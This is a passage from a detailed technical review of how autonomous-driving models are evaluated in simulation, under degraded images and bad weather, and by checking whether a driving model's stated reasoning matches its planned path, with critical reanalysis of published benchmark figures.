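TFv6 is the latest version of TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data. Its success rate is 86%, compared with 67% for the highest-scoring model in Hu and colleagues' survey at the end of 2025. It still fails on 31 of the 220 routes, but it now performs almost as well as a planner that doesn't have to recognise anything.

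Differences of a point or two mean little. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the same systems several times in *BENCH2ADVLM* and reported standard deviations of about 0.6 to 0.8 points in the Driving Score. Scores vary more between papers. SimLingo's score is 85.1, 86.02 and 87.68 in three different papers, and SparseDriveV2's published score of 89.15 is two points above the rerun. The number of routes also limits precision. If the 220 routes were a random sample of such situations, a success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

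*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a Driving Score of 86.8, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 86.97. Each paper describes its score as a new state of the art, but neither score is distinguishable from those of SimLingo or SparseDriveV2, and both are well below TFv6's.

### Longer routes

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) compares the lengths of three CARLA tests. CARLA's own 20 validation routes average 12.4 km and total 248 km. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of around 1.5 km, which total 54 km. Bench2Drive has 220 routes that total only about 33 km, so they average about 150 m, which takes less than 14 seconds to drive at 40 km/h.

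Models do much worse on longer routes. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, SimLingo scores 85.1 on Bench2Drive but 13.11 on Longest6 v2, where it completes a fifth of the average route. SimLingo, UniAD, VAD and ORION all fail to finish any Longest6 v2 route without an infraction. CLEAR starts from a model like SimLingo and adds reinforcement learning in the simulator, with 100 million training samples. It scores 39.89 on Longest6 v2 and finishes a quarter of the routes without an infraction.

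Longest6 v2 is the simpler test in one respect, because it lacks CARLA's newer and harder scenarios, as *PlanT 2.0* notes. But each route contains between 5 and 21 hazards. If a model has a 70% chance of handling each hazard, and failures are independent, it would get past five in a row 17% of the time and past 21 almost never. The Driving Score also falls with every infraction. A Bench2Drive score therefore measures how often a model handles a single hazard, usually in a town it has seen in training, and is little guide to how it would perform on a drive across a city.

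### Neural simulation and the AlpaSim challenge

CARLA's images look like a video game. Neural simulators instead render images from reconstructions of real recorded drives, often made with the same Gaussian splatting technique as pseudo-simulation. Unlike pseudo-simulation, a neural simulator keeps rendering during the drive, from wherever the model has taken the car.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source neural simulator, is the basis of the 2026 challenge with private test scenes and limits on memory and planning time. One track uses NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset (PAI-AV), and the other nuPlan, the dataset behind NAVSIM. KE:SAI lists ten countries for the test scenes. The official page, NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), lists nine of them for the PAI-AV track, so the tenth, Singapore, presumably comes from nuPlan. Each team can make three official submissions a month across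 both tracks.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, describe how the program scores a drive on the PAI-AV track. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from the route. Otherwise

score = min(p / 0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress as a share of the human driver's. A safe drive that covers 60% of the human's distance scores 0.75, and anything from 80% upwards scores 1. This is much harsher on crashes than the Driving Score, in which a completed route with one vehicle collision still earns 60 out of 100. The official ranking then combines results across scenes with a statistical method called Item Response Theory.

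The score also omits traffic lights, which is a large gap. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, warn that their entry can drive through a red light because its planner's training labels don't include the state of the lights. Their model chooses from 8,192 fixed paths, so it cannot make a tight U-turn, and it does not consider comfort.

On 22 October, while teams were still competing, NVIDIA fixed a scoring error that had failed some cars for leaving the route corridor when they had not, and it rescored the existing entries. An earlier version of the nuPlan track did not check for off-road driving. At least the top three teams in each track get extra runs, to reduce the effect of chance on the final ranking.

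### Results on AlpaSim

Lao Siji is an adapted version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Gao and colleagues report that it came third on the PAI-AV track's private leaderboard. They also tested it and six other models on 433 scenes they chose, and on two more neural simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Each simulator uses its own score, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

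| Model | AlpaSim score | AlpaSim drives scoring zero | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.119 | 349 | 0.327 | 4.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| garage | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

Only the last two models had trained in AlpaSim, and they score far higher there than the others. WA-JEPA matches them on HUGSIM. Gao and colleagues attribute the other published planners' low AlpaSim scores partly to unfamiliarity with the simulator. They also used the 433 scenes to choose Lao Siji's final settings, so its score of 0.907 is probably somewhat inflated. Garage has an advantage on Odyssey because it receives points from the recorded route. Some of Lao Siji's training drives also overlap with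 that test.

Much of Lao Siji's lead comes from a hand-written rule, applied by a separate program before the car follows a plan, that limits its speed according to the distance to the vehicle in front. Without this limit, Lao Siji causes 76 front collisions instead of 15. If the simulator follows the raw plans, Lao Siji scores 0.785, about the same as garage. Training in the simulator taught the model to stay on the road and follow the route but did not reduce front collisions. In scenes where the researchers could compare the timing, Lao Siji usually reached the point of collision before the human driver did, by a median of two seconds.

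Other papers report AlpaSim results that cannot go in this table. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) uses 60 scenes and its own definition of success, and *FlashDrive* (2026) uses 100 clips and reports distances from the recorded path. *FlashDrive* also reports that one simulated step with a VLA took 1.15 seconds, including rendering, before the researchers cut this to 0.46 seconds. At ten steps a second, a 20-second drive would take almost four minutes at the slower rate, and 433 drives run one after another would take more than a day.

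### Why models fail simple turns

*LaWanle*, which comes from largely the same group as *Lao Siji*, tests only turns. Gao and colleagues took 269 of them from AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. A replay of the human drive passed 88–100% of the turns, depending on the simulator, while none of the seven models passed more than 76% on any simulator. Most of the better models had little trouble on straight roads. On Odyssey, four models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns.

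The results depended heavily on the simulator. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim. For five models, the developers had trained on one of the simulators or reported results for it. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns on that simulator and 36% on the others. A good result on one neural simulator is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to turn.

Small errors in heading caused many failures. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, but only when the rotation was in one direction. Moving the car 5 cm sideways made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues then took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan slightly to cancel the car's heading error, and the car completed 36 of them. When they rotated the plans by the same amount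 in a random direction, it completed only three. I know of no stronger evidence that errors build up as the theory predicts.

HUGSIM's overall score shows little of this. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%. The score depends mainly on how the car handles vehicles the designers added to the scene, some of which steer towards it. A replay of the human drive, which can't react to these vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. *DriveZero* (2026) reports an average of 46.6 out of 100 as the best HUGSIM result, and that figure also depends mainly on how the car handles the added vehicles.

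### Do rendering errors distort the scores?

Reconstructed images can be blurred or distorted, especially far from the recorded path, so a model might fail because of the images rather than its driving. The available evidence suggests this effect is fairly small on average. In Cao and colleagues' test, replacing real images with rendered copies from the same positions lowered a planner's score by only 1.3 points. *LaWanle* reports that rendering faults do not explain the failed turns.

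An intermediate version of Lao Siji supports the same conclusion. It had trained only on human driving logs and had never driven in AlpaSim, but it scored 0.766 with the speed-limiting program in place, so the rendered images can't have been a serious obstacle for it. They might still be one for the other models, whose low scores also reflect unfamiliar cameras and the lack of closed-loop training. Rare rendering faults, such as a pedestrian who is hard to make out, would also have little effect on an average score.

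The challenge may provide another comparison. NVIDIA uses Harmonizer, a diffusion model that presumably cleans up the rendered images, in the PAI-AV finals but not in ordinary runs. If the same models score differently in the finals, the images could be one reason.

### Closed-loop tests for language models

Many language-based driving models give instructions in words, such as "slow down and keep left", which a simulator cannot execute. Zhang and colleagues built BENCH2ADVLM, in which a second, general-purpose language model converts these instructions into steering, throttle and brake values. In one version the second model writes the numbers itself, and in the other it chooses from a fixed list. The car then drives the 220 Bench2Drive routes.

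The four models tested on BENCH2ADVLM did badly, with success rates of 2.7% to 13.0% and Driving Scores of 33 to 44. The choice of translator made a large difference, so it is hard to tell how much of each failure is due to the model itself. Dolphins, one of the four, succeeded on 10.0% of routes with one translator and 2.7% with another, although both translators chose from a list. SimLingo, which also contains a language model but outputs its path directly, succeeds on about 70% of the same routes, so a low BENCH2ADVLM score is not evidence that language models can't drive.

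The comfort scores are another reason for caution. For all four models, the setup with the highest comfort score also had the lowest Efficiency. Cars that often crawled or stood still would produce this pattern, given the fault that *Comfortably Stuck* found in the same comfort measure.

BENCH2ADVLM also adds 220 dangerous scenarios. For each one, the researchers prompt the model under test to describe a scene, identify what could affect the next few seconds, and choose an action. Another language model combines the answers into a description of a threatening situation, and a separate program builds it in CARLA. This focuses the test on what the model identifies as important, but it could miss hazards that the model doesn't detect.

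Bench2Drive-VL, a newer benchmark, also extends Bench2Drive to vision-language models, as Wang and colleagues mention.

### Rare hazards and real roads

Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous with a real car, which is the strongest argument for using it. *LaWanle* cites a test where a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle puts the car on course for a collision, as in the European crash-safety programme Euro NCAP. UniAD crashed in 89% of the runs and VAD in 93%. In another test, with 28 kinds of hazardous event, the best of 20 learned models succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Researchers can also repeat the same event as often as they like and change one thing at a time, as with the 4° rotation.

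These scores don't give a crash rate for real roads. TFv6 fails about once per kilometre of Bench2Drive, but the benchmark's designers put a hazard in every 150 m. Estimating how often it would fail on a real road requires knowing how often each hazard occurs there and how closely the simulated version resembles it.

Simulators are particularly weak at reproducing how other people behave. In the PAI-AV track, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Gao and colleagues found that if Lao Siji stopped correctly but set off again a little late, the vehicle behind could drive into it, where a human driver would probably have waited. CARLA's traffic does react, but it follows rules that its programmers wrote.

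Real cars also have imperfect cameras, delays, and brakes that don't respond exactly as a simulator assumes. Zhang and colleagues connected their system to two small robot vehicles in a test area, where each command ran for half a second before the next image. A car at 40 km/h would travel more than 5 m in that time. KE:SAI now has a full-size research vehicle and plans to use it to study problems such as sensor noise and calibration.

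## Tests with degraded images and bad weather

Most of the scores so far come from clear images or from averages that mix good and bad weather. Bench2Drive, for example, covers 23 weather conditions, but its Driving Score is one average over all of them. To measure how fog or a broken camera affects a model, researchers have to test it on the same scenes with and without the problem.

### Measuring the drop

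Researchers first run a model on the original images of a set of scenes. They then run it again on copies with added fog, rain, snow, darkness or blur, or with one camera blacked out. The road and the traffic stay the same, so a change in the score should come from the images. Relative robustness is the share of the clean score that the model keeps:

R = S(degraded) / S(clean)

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to restyle NAVSIM scenes, for instance as heavy snow or dusk. LTF, a camera-only variant of TransFuser, had an EPDMS of 84.5 on the original images and 76.0 on the restyled ones, so its R is 76.0 / 84.5, or 0.90, a drop of about 10%.

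For displacement error, where lower is better, researchers usually report the percentage increase instead. For example, if the average error grows from 2.00 m to 2.30 m, they report a 15% increase.

### Answers from blank images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, applied the same design to questions about driving. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs, built from DriveLM, an existing set of questions about nuScenes scenes. The questions ask what an object is doing (perception), where it will go (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and how the car will steer and how fast it will go (behaviour).

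Xie and colleagues tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of degraded image, and completely black images, which leave the model with only the text of the question. The degraded images cover:

- **Weather and light:** brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain
- **The lens:** water splashes and obstructions
- **The camera:** a dead camera, lost frames and oversaturated colours
- **Blur:** motion blur and zoom blur
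- **Data transmission:** bit errors, reduced colours and video compression

GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 for its planning answers on clean images, 75.4 on degraded ones and 73.2 with no image at all, so its stable score on degraded images may not show robustness. Human volunteers' scores on the behaviour questions fell from 69.5 on clean images to 54.1 on degraded ones.

The planning scores come from another language model, which also gives credit for good explanations. Multiple-choice accuracy is easier to interpret, and Xie and colleagues report it for seven models.

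| Accuracy (%) | Perception, clean | Perception, no image | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
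| Human | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

Four of the seven models did about as well on perception without the image as with it, so their scores on clean images are poor evidence that they were using the image. The other three lost between 20 and 37 points. Two of these scored well below chance, possibly because they declined to answer.

On the behaviour questions, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images, about what guessing among four options would give, so removing the image could hardly lower its score. A small drop can mean that a model is robust, that it ignores the image, or that it couldn't answer the question in the first place.

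Relative robustness (R) can't separate these cases, and choosing by R alone would favor Dolphins, a VLM built for driving, over the human volunteers. Dolphins scored 9.6 on perception with clean images and 10.8 with degraded ones, for an R of 1.13. By the same scoring, the volunteers dropped from 47.7 to 38.3, for an R of 0.80, though their scores are low partly because they didn't write explanations.

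For multiple-choice tests, subtracting the chance score c from both results helps:

R′ = (S(degraded) − c) / (S(clean) − c)

LLaVA-NeXT's perception accuracy fell from 55.0% to 34.5% without an image. The model kept only about 5% of its margin over guessing (R′ ≈ 0.05), so its R of 0.63 overstates how much ability it retained.

### Why the usual scores missed this

One cause is unbalanced answers. In DriveLM, the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice behaviour questions is "going straight". A model that always gives this answer scores over 70% without an image, and training on the dataset encourages models to give it. The same bias towards straight driving let planners without cameras do well on nuScenes.

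Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers, but many questions still contain hints because they name a camera and give an object's position in that camera's image. Qwen2-VL could often guess what the object was doing from these details alone.

The metrics for written answers were another problem. ROUGE and BLEU, which come from research on summarisation and translation, measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "slow down for the bus", the answer "slow down for the car" matches four of the five words but names the wrong object. DriveLM's own model scored especially well on these metrics because it had learned the expected phrasing in training.

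A language-model judge helps only if it is given enough information. Xie and colleagues found that scores separated the models better when the judge also received a detailed rubric, the question and facts about the scene. Even then, a judge that rewards fluent explanations can give a plausible guess a high score.

The models could detect at least some of the damage. When Xie and colleagues asked which kind of bad weather or lighting an image showed, the 7B version of Qwen2-VL was right 76.7% of the time. When the question mentioned the damage, some models began to say that they couldn't tell, and their accuracy fell, by 13 points for GPT-4o on dark images. For a car, admitting that the image is too dark is much better than guessing confidently, but an accuracy score counts the admission as an error, just like a wrong guess, and counts a lucky guess as correct.

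These 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that used DriveBench-style questions with a hidden test set. The best team scored 61.0 using InternVL3-8B, extra training on damaged images, and a vote among several models. The baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 43.5.

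The competition results suggest that recognising image damage is now the easy part of the task. The winners identified the damage in 100% of cases but answered only 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly, compared with 79% for the baseline they beat overall. The leaderboard also ranks general ability on a hard test without separating clean from degraded images, so a team could win without making its model any less sensitive to fog.

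### Yes-or-no questions and changed weather

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. A program derived the correct answers from existing labels, such as the weather, the time of day and the position of each object.

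On the weather questions, overall accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 78.3%. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was right on 68% of the questions whose answer was yes and 66% of those whose answer was no. SmolVLM was right on 44% and 86% respectively, because it tends to answer no whatever the image shows, so in a car it would miss more than half of the things it should warn about.

All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, although night scenes should be harder in a test of vision. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the correct answer is more often yes at night, which favors models that tend to recommend caution. That can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLM also did better at night even though it tends to answer no.

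To test the effect of weather directly, Gangisetty and colleagues made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes and counted how often each model changed its answer. Rates ranged from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma, with an average of 29%.

They treat a low figure as a sign that a model ignores the weather. This is plausible for Moondream, which also answers yes far too often. But the measure counts every changed answer, including changes from right to wrong, and the correct answer to many questions, such as whether a pedestrian is present, shouldn't depend on the weather. PaliGemma has the highest figure, yet LLaVA-OneVision is more accurate overall. The share of changes that are correct would be a better measure.

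The models handled rewording fairly well, giving consistent answers to 79–87% of rephrased weather questions. They did badly when the researchers added a "not". Five of the six scored between 37% and 52%, which is about chance or worse, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%. On a second set of questions, about junctions in nuScenes, even Qwen2.5-VL scored only 57%.

The junction questions also tested spatial understanding, such as whether a vehicle is to the left. Qwen2.5-VL again had the best overall score, at 78.8%. But the published accuracies imply that about three-quarters of the correct answers are "no", so always answering "no" would score around 75%, higher than the other five models. On questions about what the car should do, the six models scored between 51% and 62%.

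Finally, Gangisetty and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one. Some models refused to answer, while others still gave confident driving advice, as the DriveBench models had done. Small open models evidently still had this problem in 2026, but the study didn't test any large commercial model.

### What the sensors can see in real bad weather

Both of these benchmarks add bad weather to images by computer, but *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses real fog, rain, sleet and snow from K-Radar, a driving dataset with synchronised camera, lidar and radar. Each object has a visibility label for each sensor: 2 if the sensor shows the object fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all. A parked car in thick fog might get 0 for the camera, 1 for lidar and 2 for radar.

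The test set has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 moments. The questions cover how visible objects are to each sensor, where the objects are, and what the car should do given the uncertainty. VLMs receive the lidar and radar data as top-down images of the scene.

Yan and colleagues tested 15 existing models. Visibility was the hardest subject for most of them, with average scores from 14% to 55%. Scores on spatial questions ranged from 29% to 88%.

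In the decision tests, twelve of the 15 models chose the right cautious action more than 90% of the time, but the same twelve scored only 42–79% when judging whether a given path was safe. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the need for caution without identifying the danger. The high scores for choosing actions may have a simpler explanation. If the cautious option is nearly always correct, a model can score well by always choosing it, without understanding the scene. A car that slows down for everything may also cause other problems.

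Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in all three subjects among existing models, but Yan and colleagues had used it to refine the visibility labels and the questions. They had also used Qwen3-VL-32B, which came second on decisions, to help write the questions. People with PhD-level training checked the questions afterwards, which should limit the two models' advantage, but it would be better to test models that were not used to make the benchmark.

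The effect of the weather itself is unclear. In Yan and colleagues' breakdown, seven of the 11 existing models judge visibility better in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal weather, which contradicts their statement that most models do best in normal weather. GPT-5, for example, scores 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet. The row for one of the other four models is identical to another model's row, probably because of a copying error.

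### What synthetic and real weather each leave out

GPT-5's result in sleet probably doesn't mean that sleet helps, because the sleet recordings show different roads and objects from the normal ones, and the correct answers may also be distributed differently. This is the basic weakness of testing in naturally bad weather. Wang and colleagues make the same point about rainy driving data, which often comes from different places, so a failure could be due to either the rain or the road.

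Synthetic degradation solves this problem by changing only the image, and it lets researchers set the severity. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) matches its two fog levels to visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m. A visibility figure is more useful than a label such as "severity 3" to a manufacturer whose operational design domain specifies a minimum visibility.

Real bad weather changes more than the camera image. Wet roads lengthen braking distances, other drivers slow down, and pedestrians hold umbrellas or hurry. A drop of water may also stay on one lens for several seconds while the other cameras remain clear. Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied each disturbance to all cameras at once and to each frame independently, and they list the lack of continuity between frames as a limitation.

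Synthetic tests also often degrade only the camera images. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds matching fog, snow, rain, blur and brightness faults to the lidar data, but leaves it unchanged in darkness, which doesn't affect lidar. The choice of sensors can change scores considerably. In real night scenes that Yan and colleagues took from another dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 64% of questions correctly from the camera alone and 73% with lidar added. In rain, adding lidar raised its accuracy from 56% to 63%. A robustness score for a camera-only model is therefore hard to compare with one for a model that also has lidar.

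Good results may not carry over between real and synthetic bad weather. Yan and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B partly on real bad weather, which raised its visibility score from 44% to 65%. On DriveBench's clean images and four of its synthetic conditions, the model improved in all 20 comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. The two tests also use different questions, so the kind of weather is only one possible reason for the smaller gains.

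### Planned paths from degraded images

All of the benchmark results above, except LTF's, concern answers to questions. Xie and colleagues chose questions because they distrusted open-loop planning scores. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also examines answers, measuring how accurate and well calibrated they are when camera images deteriorate, even though one of the models it tests, Alpamayo-1.5, can plan a path. Whether a model correctly describes fog or a wet road may not predict whether it brakes in time.

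*The Constant Eye* measures planning itself. Wang and colleagues made the navdream benchmark by restyling each of 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten ways. They report EPDMS for three kinds of planner on five styles that none of the models saw in training. The last two columns show the drop in EPDMS after training on the other five styles, and after replacing the planner's image-processing network with DINOv3, a general vision model whose weights they kept fixed.

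| Planner | Original | Restyled | Drop | Drop after training on other styles | Drop with fixed DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The 10% drop hides larger changes in safety. LTF's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 97.8 to 94.7, so its shortfall from a perfect 100 more than doubled, from 2.2 points to 5.3. Its shortfall on staying on the road grew from 7.6 points to 12.5.

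The DINOv3 results suggest that much of this fragility comes from how developers train the vision part of a planner. When Wang and colleagues let a smaller DINOv3 adapt during planner training, its score on restyled images fell by 7.5%, compared with 2.2% when they kept it fixed. The adapted version did slightly better on the standard test, so a developer who looks only at the usual leaderboard would choose the less robust model.

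Navdream is only partly a weather test, because its styles include "vintage photo" and "CARLA toy" as well as heavy rain and snow. It also scores plans by what was appropriate in the original weather. GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9 on the restyled images, and in one example it planned to stay almost still. Some slowing down would be sensible in heavy snow, but EPDMS would still penalise it. Any test that changes the weather but keeps the old reference drive has this problem.

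### A driving VLA in fog and noise

*Lost in Fog* is the most detailed study of a VLA's planned paths under these conditions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, ran the company's Alpamayo R1 model on 1,996 recorded clips, each in its original form and with eight disturbances: four levels of random pixel noise, darker and brighter images, and light and heavy fog. They compared the path the model planned for the next 6.4 seconds with the human driver's.

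| Images | Average displacement error (m) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 |
| Darkened to 40% brightness | 2.06 |
| Light fog | 2.06 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 |
| Heaviest noise | 2.30 |
| No images: constant speed, straight ahead | 6.32 |

Heavy fog added an average of 9 cm to the error. The type of scene matters far more. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports that, for the same clips with clean images, errors ranged from 1.31 m for keeping in lane to 3.11 m for turning right. The heaviest noise increased the error most when the car had to respond to a stop signal (by up to 0.36 m) or follow another vehicle (by up to 0.34 m).

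Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that these averages understate the danger. Under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of the planned paths differed from the clean plan by more than "5 m", which they say is enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. A difference of 5 m by their formula is not enough for that. The formula takes the square root of the summed squared differences at all 64 points of the path, so the result grows with the number of points. If every point moved by the same distance d, the result would be √64 × d, or 8d, so 5 m would correspond to about 0.6 m per point.

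A shift of 0.6 m can still matter beside a cyclist, and some clips had much larger shifts. But a larger shift doesn't always mean a more dangerous plan, because a noisy image can also move the plan closer to the human's path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj couldn't calculate collisions or off-road driving from their data, so their study doesn't show whether Alpamayo R1 is safe in fog.

None of the six standard image filters tested as a defence made a statistically significant difference. The filters reduced the largest shifts but made the small ones worse, so leaving a filter on all the time could do more harm than good.

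### Collision rates on damaged nuScenes images

Several papers on new planners test robustness on nuScenes-C, a version of the nuScenes validation set with 27 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They count how often the planned path collides with something in the recording. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that its planner's collision rate roughly doubles, from a very low 0.08% on clean images to 0.16–0.17% in snow, rain or fog. *DIVER* (2025) reports rates of 0.05% on clean images and 0.09%, 0.15% and 0.21% in snow, rain and fog respectively.

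These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two planners, because the papers report different results for an older planner, SparseDrive, that both test. *GraphWorld* reports a SparseDrive collision rate of 0.30% in snow and 0.31% in rain, while *DIVER* reports 0.17% and 0.35%. The difference in snow is larger than the gap between the two new planners. The papers may have used different severity levels or versions of SparseDrive.

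The choice of metric can also reverse a conclusion about whether training helped. *RoCA* (2025) reports results for a smaller version of SparseDrive in low light, before and after extra training on dark images with the correct paths supplied. The training reduced the average L2 error from 0.577 m to 0.547 m but raised the collision rate from 0.145% to 0.228%. With motion blur, both metrics improved.

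A model can also adjust itself while driving, without labelled data. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests this on six planners at the most severe noise level. The average recovery rate is 36.4% for L2 error and 30.0% for collisions, so most of the performance loss remains. The study also covers fog, snow, changes in brightness and errors in the car's estimated position.

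### Few tests let the car drive on

These planning tests don't show what happens after the first bad plan, when a small error can grow, as it did in the simulated turns.

Closed-loop tests with controlled image faults exist, but they are small or narrow. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) replays CARLA routes with a faulty camera, a faulty lidar or both. The fault lasts for the whole route, which is a good imitation of a dirty lens. The paper uses the usual Driving Score, but it defines robustness by comparison with a similar model that lacks the proposed improvement. This comparison shows whether the improvement helps, but a safety assessor would also want to know how much worse the car drives with faulty sensors than with working ones.

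*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) varies the strength of the damage and the share of the input it affects, which shows roughly where performance collapses. The damage includes noise, glare, flickering contrast and blocked parts of the image. Filtering out suspect images kept performance higher for longer. But the agent attempts only three short tasks in CARLA: obeying a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road.

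Neither study tests a VLA. The evidence on VLAs in bad weather therefore consists mainly of their answers to questions and single plans they made from recorded scenes. Even a closed-loop test with realistic fog would cover only part of the problem if the simulated tyres gripped as they would on a dry road.

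## Tests of whether stated reasoning matches the driving

A tester can check whether a driving VLA's written reasoning describes the scene accurately, whether it is coherent, whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, and whether the reasoning influences the path.

People can judge from the text and video whether the reasoning is true and coherent, and they can compare the stated manoeuvre with the planned path. Testing whether the reasoning influences the path requires an experiment that changes the text, like the one Tang and colleagues propose. Fluent text is weak evidence by itself, because many VLMs confidently answer questions about images they can't see, and a model can describe a junction correctly but misapply the local traffic rules.

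### The Alpamayo models

Most of the evidence comes from NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which researchers can download and run. An Alpamayo model first writes a sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". A second part of the network then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds, using the image features and the network's internal record of the sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the images can also influence it directly.

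The studies cover three versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. Alpamayo-R1 (renamed Alpamayo 1 in January 2026) and Alpamayo 1.5 (released in March 2026) each have about 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 2 Super, which followed in August, has 34 billion, according to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's research on R1 included reinforcement learning to make the model's paths agree with its reasoning, but the released weights did not go through that step, according to *Alpamayo 1*, NVIDIA's documentation for the public model. Any published gains from the step therefore don't apply to the R1 that outsiders download. Other papers describe R1's training in both ways. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that NVIDIA used this reinforcement learning, while *VLADriveBench* and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues,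 2026), a study from the Korean university KAIST, treat R1 as a model without reinforcement learning.

Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, as NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) confirms. Manalu and colleagues say this is the only difference between the two models, but 1.5 also has a newer vision-language network and was trained on more data. Comparing the two therefore can't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

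### How often the reasoning is right

Yu and colleagues built the benchmark DriveAlignBench from 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 that they recorded in the AlpaSim simulator. Each output consists of a sentence and a path. An annotator read each sentence and watched the video without seeing the path. The reasoning counted as reliable if its claims about the scene were accurate, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre.

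The reasoning was reliable in 100 of the 150 outputs. Of the 50 failures, 43 included a false or unsupported claim about the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe, and 6 were incoherent; a few had two of these faults. In one case, the model wrote that it would keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed moving left, towards an oncoming car, to overtake.

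| Stated decision | Reliable outputs |
|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Keep to a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

Alpamayo 1.5 does best when its decision depends on things that are plainly visible. It does worse in manoeuvres that require judging a gap or working out how the lanes connect, where a mistake is more likely to involve another road user.

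Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable sentences with their paths, and 26 did not match. A mismatched path might stay in its lane when the stated plan is to change lanes, or only slow down when the stated reasoning requires a stop. So 74 of the 150 outputs, just under half, had both reliable reasoning and a matching path.

Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%). If mismatches were unrelated to safety, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in a thousand samples. The 27% is a rough estimate, because with only 26 mismatched paths the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 48%.

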